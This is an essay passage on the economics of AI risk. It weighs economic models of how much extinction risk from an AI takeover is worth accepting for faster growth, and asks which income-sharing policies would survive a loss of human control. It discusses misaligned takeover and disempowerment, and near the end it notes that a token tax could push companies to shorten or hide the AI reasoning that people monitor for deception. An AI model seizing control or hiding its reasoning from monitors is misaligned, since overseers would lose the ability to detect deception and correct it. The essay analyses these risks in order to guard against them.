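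The planner would accept a much higher risk of extinction if it came in the distant future. At θ = 1.5, even a takeover that was certain to kill everyone would be acceptable if the deaths came at least 196 years later. This follows from the same calculation as the 0.28%. At a 3% discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for e^(−0.03 × 196), or about 0.28%, of what it counts for today, so everything after that date makes up roughly 0.28% of the total. At a 1% discount rate, the deaths would have to come at least 613 years later. If the yearly danger instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner at θ = 1.5 would almost never accept a takeover.

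### What a year of life is worth

These results depend on an easily missed assumption about how far today's consumption is above subsistence. Growiec and Prettner's tables can be reproduced exactly by assuming that it is 47,000 times the subsistence level. At θ = 1.5, this implies that people today already have more than 99% of the maximum possible well-being and that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption.

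*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), uses a far lower value of life. US policymakers typically value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. Average consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six years of consumption. The last column below keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

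| θ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Value of a year of life this implies, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

At θ = 1.5, changing the assumed value of life raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 16%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both estimates fall between the two acceptable levels, so the choice of value could reverse the decision on whether faster growth justifies the risk.

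A planner might have good reasons to value human survival more than people value their own lives. Extinction prevents all later generations from existing, and Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His figure also comes from how people deal with small risks, and they might demand much more to accept a large one. A higher value would have to be justified by arguments like these. But the value of 430 years follows from the level chosen for subsistence, and 47,000 years is hard to defend on any grounds. The 0.28% is therefore best read as the limit for an extremely cautious planner.

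### Longer lives as a reason to gamble

Jones also has a simpler model in which people decide each year whether to keep using a dangerous AI. Each additional year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people keep using the AI. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, so they should stop immediately.

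As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they stop taking the risk once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them. At θ = 1 this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and people have run a one in three risk of extinction. At θ = 2 they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

Jones then considers a single gamble, as Growiec and Prettner do, and allows AI to improve medicine as well as raise consumption. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and the annual death rate is 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI might halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction.

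| θ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At θ = 2 and θ = 3, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does, because each extra dollar adds less to well-being than the one before, while an extra good year of life adds as much as any other. People who fear an early death from AI would also want a cure for cancer, for the same reason.

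Caring more about the future can lead this planner to accept more risk. If AI brought only wealth, the acceptable risk would fall towards zero with the discount rate, because an endless future would be at stake. But with the lower death rate, Jones finds that a planner who barely discounts the future would accept a risk of about 91%. That planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and lower mortality makes this total enormous. Few people would accept such a high risk of extinction for that reason, so the result counts against the welfare measure at least as much as it supports taking the risk.

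### Comparing a takeover with AI that people control

Both models compare risky AI with a future in which AI changes very little. People may have a better alternative, because AI under human control could also raise growth and cure diseases.

Suppose controlled AI brings growth of 10% a year, and a benevolent takeover would bring 30%. With Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions and θ = 1.5, the acceptable chance of extinction falls by about two-thirds, from 0.28% to 0.10%. Using Jones's value of life, it falls from 16% to 5.4%. The researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10% then looks too high to accept, particularly since it covers all futures. The risk would be higher if we counted only those in which AI takes over.

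The case for risking extinction to gain longer lives is even weaker if people could gain them from AI they controlled. In Jones's model at θ = 2, a halved death rate and 10% growth justify a 29% risk of extinction. If controlled AI could provide both, and a takeover would only raise growth from 10% to 30%, the acceptable risk would be 1.2%. Almost all of the 29% risk would therefore be accepted for benefits that people might get without giving up control.

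Cures might arrive more slowly if AI stays under human control. If human approval delayed a cure by ten years, many people would die waiting for it, and a defender of faster AI could fairly count those deaths against human control. The relevant number is how many more lives an AI takeover would save than controlled AI could, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Human control also has dangers that Growiec and Prettner leave out of their baseline. Gilson (2026) reports that one of Jones's two worst cases is someone using AI to make a virus that kills everyone, which could happen while people are in charge. If keeping control carried a 1% chance of such an attack, and a takeover would prevent it, the acceptable risk from the takeover at θ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 1.3%. By the same reasoning, better protection against misuse is a good substitute for handing over power.

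### If people survive a bad takeover

Growiec and Prettner's gamble has only two results, a lasting benevolent takeover or no human welfare at all, so it treats permanent disempowerment as if it were death. To see how much this matters, suppose that people survive a bad takeover with a fraction f of the welfare they would have had without one. The planner is now indifferent when

(1 − p)W_A + p·f·W₀ = W₀

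At θ = 1.5, W₀ is 99.72% of W_A, so the acceptable probability of a bad takeover is

p = 0.0028 / (1 − 0.9972f)

The table also shows how much people would have to consume, at a constant level, to have that welfare.

| f | Acceptable risk on Growiec and Prettner's scale | Consumption, relative to today | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of life | Consumption, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
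| 0 | 0.28% | Dead or at subsistence | 16% | Dead, or as badly off |
| 0.5 | 0.56% | 0.008% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 65% | 83% |

On Growiec and Prettner's scale, people living on 0.2% of today's consumption would keep 90% of their welfare. At 12% of today's consumption, f would be about 0.99 and the acceptable risk about 22%. Jones's value of life gives a more believable result, in which people would lose a tenth of their welfare if their consumption fell 17% below today's level and never grew again.

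Whether a bad takeover would kill people therefore matters far more than how rich the survivors would be. The planner would accept only a small risk unless survival were close to certain. Suppose half of all bad takeovers killed everyone and the other half left people with 90% of their welfare. The average f would be 0.45, and the acceptable risk on Growiec and Prettner's scale would be only 0.51%.

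These calculations include only consumption, so they leave out any harm from losing freedom. Economics can't determine how much that loss matters. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without any say in the future is worth half as much as one with a say should set f to 0.5. Others might set it near 1, because most people already have little influence over world affairs.

The value of f could also be negative, if an AI kept people alive in misery worse than death. At f = −0.5, the acceptable risk drops to 0.19%.

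### Whether slow growth is safe

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat a stagnant economy as perfectly safe. People already have nuclear weapons and can alter viruses. If such technologies could destroy civilisation in any given year, slower growth might just mean more years of exposure to them.

Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until someone invents a reliable defence. If the invention takes 100 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If faster research delivers it in ten years, the risk is about 1%. Greater wealth could also lower the risk. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk first rises with development and later falls. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve",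 and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

This argument covers what they call state risk, which lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing something new. In a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that doing the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged, but that the total increases if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimenting. For example, if working twice as fast made each year four times as dangerous and halved the number of years, the total risk would double.

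An AI takeover looks much more like a transition risk than a risk that builds up over time. The main danger comes when people hand over power to AI, rather than from each year they wait at today's level of technology. Rushing could increase that danger by leaving less time for testing.

A commenter on the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that if risk is low today and would become very high before falling, stagnation might be safer than going through the dangerous period. The commenter also points out that society could spend more on safety without changing its growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for some exceptions of this kind. They expect acceleration to raise risk when policy fails badly enough or when the acceleration itself is dangerous, and a hurried takeover could meet both conditions.

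The argument that wealth leads to safety also requires somebody to spend the wealth on safety. People can't do that after an AI takeover, so this part of the argument supports growth under human control and gives little reason to give up control for more growth.

Growiec and Prettner consider the dangers that AI might remove, such as pandemics and nuclear war. If those dangers carried a 0.01% chance of extinction a year and a benevolent takeover ended them, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would roughly double, to 0.6%. But Growiec and Prettner think AI is far more dangerous than the threats it might remove, and it could make some of them worse, for instance by designing new pathogens.

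### Who takes the risk and who gets the gains

Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies, rather than a single planner who weighs everyone's welfare, to decide how much risk to take. They suspect that these leaders fear existential risk exceptionally little. Competition could also push these leaders to take risks they would rather avoid. If they acted on a θ of 1 while the public's θ was 1.5, they would expose everyone to about 160 times as much risk as the public would accept.

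People would also accept different risks depending on how much they consume. In Jones's yearly model at θ = 2, a person with average US consumption would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone with half the average would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. Poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and, in this narrow economic sense, less to lose. By the same logic, billionaires should be the most cautious, but those who run AI companies don't behave that way.

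Poor people should not risk their lives for wealth that would go to others. Growiec and Prettner leave the division of gains out of their calculations, and they acknowledge that this makes a misaligned takeover look less bad than it might be. With Jones's value of life and θ = 1.5, a person whose consumption would grow by 30% a year would accept a risk of up to 16%, while a person whose consumption would grow by only 3% a year would accept about 3%. People who would face the same risk of death but gain nothing should accept no additional risk.

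This is a strong objection to using average growth to justify a takeover. Promising to share the gains answers it only if people could enforce the promise afterwards, and a takeover removes that power. People could then rely on the promise only as far as they trusted the AI's values.

### Paying for safety, or waiting

Jones (2025) assumes instead that AI will arrive anyway, and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000. But safety spending is worthwhile only to the extent that it works, so the amount people should spend can be much lower than the value of removing the risk.

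In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending a full year's output on safety would remove a quarter of that risk, and unlimited spending could remove half. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This figure excludes the welfare of future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%.

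None of these inputs is well known, so Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk varied between 0 and 2% and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk.

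Growiec and Prettner's figures are higher still. Even at θ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But this is the value of complete protection, which no research programme can provide. Jones's lower figures are a better guide to how much to spend, although they depend on guesses about how well safety research works. Actual spending on safety research is tiny by either standard. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020, when 1% of US output was more than $200 billion.

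Jones also points out that it may be best to delay using AI until further work no longer reduces the risk. A later forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends his model. Its results, as corrected in August 2025, show that pausing first is the best policy for some parameter values.

Jones's assumptions imply a rough limit on how long to wait. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay causes extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. A planner who treats those deaths as equivalent to a 0.5% chance of extinction should wait another year if doing so reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points, plus a little for the forgone growth. A planner who thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths should wait longer, as should one who expects AI under human control to deliver some of the cures in the meantime.

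## Which economic policies depend on keeping control

Every scheme for replacing wages needs somebody who can make the owners of the machines pay, so none of the main ones would reliably survive an AI takeover. The schemes differ more in how well they would last if humans kept control but a small group held all of it. That group could cancel payments from the government's budget more easily than it could take back assets that people already own.

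| Policy | Control shared widely | Control held by a few | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income (regular cash for everyone) | Works while voters support it | Rulers can cut it in any budget | Continues only if the AI wants it to |
| Public wealth fund | Works, and gives the state a say as a shareholder | Rulers run the fund and can keep its income | The fund owns shares that no court can enforce |
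| Capital tax | Works if capital can't escape abroad | Rulers can exempt themselves | No government can collect it from the AI |
| Tax on AI use | Works for AI that companies sell to customers | The companies that measure the use may belong to the rulers | The AI would report its own use |
| Wide share ownership | Works, even if a later government cuts benefits | Lasts while rulers honour ordinary people's shares | Helps only if seizing the shares isn't worth the AI's trouble |

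### Capital taxes and a basic income

Rich countries have long raised most of their money by taxing work and consumption, as Mint's *How to share the AI windfall* points out. Full automation would leave very little pay to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, quote a formula for the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

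Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the government taxes it. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital earns 40% of income, but only 5% when capital earns 95%.

Capital would have to supply the money instead, and the larger its share of output, the lower the tax rate can be. A basic income worth 11% of output requires a 27.5% tax on capital income when capital earns 40% of output, but only an 11% tax once capital earns all of it. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could pay for a basic income of this size without additional taxes once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. This result concerns the size of the profits, not whether a government could get hold of them.

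Growiec and colleagues survey many proposals, from robot permits to taxes on land and energy, and conclude that in a fully automated economy only those that share out ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality for long. Because software is easy to copy, computers and robots become the bottleneck, and their share of income rises towards 100%. Growiec and colleagues therefore want a basic income to rise with capital income. In the earlier land example, a fixed payment that starts at 11% of output would shrink to 0.3% after output grows 40-fold.

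The owners of the machines pay for these policies, tax offices and courts enforce them, and only voters protect them from repeal. Even if a government wants to keep paying, its taxpayers may move abroad. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends that countries coordinate their AI taxes to prevent this. The report draws on 26 crisis games that the research institute ran with former officials, business leaders and others. The games show what well-informed people worry about, but they don't test whether coordination would work.

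### Public funds and shares for everyone

A government can tax a company only where that company does business, but a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. Partly for this reason, Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives them very little. A public wealth fund gives more, because the state can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws. "Universal basic capital", in which the government gives people shares of their own, gives more still.

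In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would let every citizen invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objects that OpenAI doesn't say who would pay for it, and that American governments already manage pension money badly. If taxes pay for the fund, it depends on the same tax collection as a basic income, at least until its own returns can sustain it.

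A public fund also has to choose between paying people now and keeping its share of the economy. Suppose a fund starts with 20% of all capital and pays out half of its returns, like the slower-saving family in the earlier example. If private owners' wealth grows as fast as the faster-saving family's, the fund owns only about 5% of all capital after 30 years. If a few people are in control, a bigger fund may not help anyone else, just as oil money did not help most people in Equatorial Guinea.

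Individual shares are harder to take away than a basic income, because a government can end a basic income by dropping it from the budget but would have to expropriate millions of people to cancel their shares. If those people hold the same kind of share as the rich, a law that cancels their shares also threatens the rich. A special class of "citizen shares" would lack this protection, because the government could abolish it without touching anyone else's property.

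There are good reasons to give people shares and restrict their sale, at least for a while. Trammell and Ho take seriously the objection that people should get cash instead and buy shares if they want them, since the state doesn't usually choose what people buy. But people used to living on wages may save too little, and small investors can't buy into many private companies. Widespread ownership may also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics.

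Some AI companies have offered shares voluntarily. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" for problems that AI causes, and Elon Musk says he intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX. Of the two, only Musk's plan would give particular people property that a court can defend, because no particular person has a claim on a fund that pays for good causes.

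Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version of share ownership, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. People could then withhold capital as strikers now withhold their labour. This is the only proposal that tries to replace workers' lost leverage directly. It might work against a small ruling group, but an AI strong enough to take over could probably disable the switches first. The proposal would also be extremely dangerous, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. If a million people had switches and one in 10,000 misused theirs each year, there would be 100 attacks on important equipment a year.

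### A tax on tokens

AI language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on that bill. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that charges a customer $1 owes the government $0.10.

The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, wherever the data centre is. Greece or Argentina could therefore raise money from American AI, so this is one of the few proposals that would help countries with no AI companies of their own.

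AI companies could cheat by under-reporting tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to check the figures in up to three steps:

1. They compare the reported number with their own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, they charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil companies.
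3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model generates text.

Researchers haven't yet made either of the first two steps work, so tax authorities would for now have to rely on the third, which is the most intrusive. A company that runs an open model on its own computers would escape all three. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

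The tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another, so that it wouldn't discourage investment. If households spend $100 on AI services and businesses spend $900, a 10% tax raises $10, instead of the $100 it would raise without the exemption. The exemption makes sense while people buy most of the economy's final output. In something like the production web, where automated companies trade mainly with one another, almost all AI use would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues deliberately set aside the stage at which AI replaces all human work and consumes resources itself, because only the most extreme forecasts include it. Their proposal is therefore mainly a way to raise money during the transition.

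Powerful governments could also block it. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs on those that refused to withdraw the tax. Irwin and colleagues think a group as large as the European Union could resist such threats. That is plausible, but a small country probably couldn't resist them alone.

### Proposals that take control for granted

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind and wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. Agency is a welcome criterion because a policy can keep people comfortable and still leave them unable to defend that policy. On Trammell and Ho's ranking,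 for instance, a basic income would do worse on agency than share ownership, even if it were much easier to introduce.

A Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies with an automated method and favours a gradual strategy built around a negative income tax, in which the government pays people whose income falls below a threshold. If the threshold is $20,000 and the government makes up half the difference, somebody who earns $10,000 receives $5,000 and somebody who earns nothing receives $10,000. Once wages disappear, this becomes a basic income for people without property and has the same weakness. According to its abstract, the paper considers cases ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour. The abstract doesn't mention loss of control, and a policy that does well in all of those cases could still stop working after an AI takeover.

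The economists' statement "We Must Act Now", published on 13 July 2026, is much less specific and only four sentences long. By then, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and asks leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026).

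The statement names no policy and doesn't discuss who should own AI, how to divide its output or what to do if people lose control of it. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything. So many economists could agree to the statement probably because it is so short, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes that it doesn't claim to have answers. But the goal of having AI complement people applies only in the years before full automation.

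### The case for acting before full automation

Korinek, one of the organisers, says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Irwin and colleagues give a political reason for hurrying, which is that governments should pass AI taxes while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. (They wrongly include Oman among oil states where most people live in abject poverty.)

After full automation, workers would have to ask for a new benefit without the leverage they have today. An existing benefit would be easier to defend, because its recipients know exactly what they would lose, courts may treat it as a right, and its opponents need a majority to end it.

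However, the defenders of an early scheme also lose their leverage, so starting early protects it only temporarily. A scheme with a 5% chance of repeal each year has a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 74% if the yearly chance of repeal is 1%. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for reforms that are hard to undo, such as giving people shares, and weaker for payments that each new government can reconsider.

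AI companies have started to propose redistribution, but Andy Hall doubts that this can work. In an essay quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *Achieving Abel* (2026), he argues that the people affected usually force a social contract on the powerful, and that the public hasn't yet decided what it wants. If he is right, the best time to act is after job losses have made people angry but before they have lost the power to respond. That period could be short, since wages collapse after about three years in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario.

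RAND suggests preparing emergency payments that start automatically when job losses pass a threshold. This avoids a slow debate during a crisis, but a scheme that hasn't paid anybody has no recipients to defend it. A small payment that starts now and grows as labour's share of income falls would be politically safer, though it would cost money even if AI never caused mass unemployment.

### The case against hurrying

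*Universal Basic Income?*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, focuses mainly on the risk of that last possibility. Efficiency gains in one industry have usually made customers richer and created jobs in other industries. A basic income introduced too early might lead many people to take up work that few customers want, such as writing novels, while employers still needed them.

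Early rules can also tax the wrong thing. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a government taxes the number of calculations an AI performs, a company can halve its tax bill by halving the calculations needed for the same job, while displacing just as much human work. If efficiency doubled every year, the tax on each job would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years.

Taxes can also slow useful automation. Nicastro cites work from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, linking higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents. Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes drive innovative firms away, and propose waiting until AI profits are very large before charging the full rate. Waiting would reduce the damage, but by then the companies might be strong enough to refuse to pay.

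Supporters of early action can reply that voters can repeal a bad tax while they still have power, but may never get another chance to pass one they put off. This is a good reply, but if existing schemes do acquire defenders, bad schemes will too, which will make them harder to repeal.

### Measures that act on control itself

Safety research, outside audits and slower deployment don't pay anybody an income, but the income schemes depend on them. Let p be the chance of a takeover and s the chance that a scheme survives if there isn't one. Ignoring any help from a benevolent AI, the chance that the scheme keeps paying is

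(1 − p)s

If p is 20% and s is 50%, the scheme has a 40% chance of working. Halving the risk of takeover raises that to 45%, while a better design that raises s to 75% raises it to 60%. If p is 60%, the scheme starts with a 20% chance, and halving the risk of takeover raises it to 35%, while the better design raises it to 30%. This comparison counts only income. A takeover might also kill people, which is a much stronger reason to prevent one.

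The two kinds of policy help each other in some respects. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what AI companies report. A government that could do this would also be better able to tax those companies. A register of chips would help inspectors find both untaxed AI and unsafe AI. Slower deployment would give safety researchers more time and let workers keep their leverage longer.

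A government that depends on AI revenue has a reason not to slow AI down. If taxes on AI supplied 30% of its revenue, a three-month halt would cost it 7.5% of a year's revenue. Citizens who relied on AI dividends might also oppose a halt. A reserve large enough to keep up payments during a long pause would reduce this conflict of interest, and so would a fund that owned farms, housing and power stations as well as AI companies.

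A token tax could also make AI harder to supervise. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue in an essay on the DeepMind Institute's site that people should preserve the ability to read this reasoning so that they can monitor AI for deception. If the tax covered reasoning tokens, companies would have an incentive to shorten the reasoning. Governments could exempt these tokens, but companies could then hide taxable work in them.

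The hardest conflict is over who holds power. A few licensed companies under close inspection would be easier to stop in an emergency than millions of independent owners, but they would concentrate control. RAND's players repeatedly worried that such companies could resist oversight and capture politics. Giving every citizen their own robots and computing power would protect people better against a small ruling group, but it would make dangerous AI much harder to find and switch off. Shares avoid part of this problem because many people can own a company while inspectors watch only a few data centres. The inspectors, and whoever appoints them, would still have a great deal of power.
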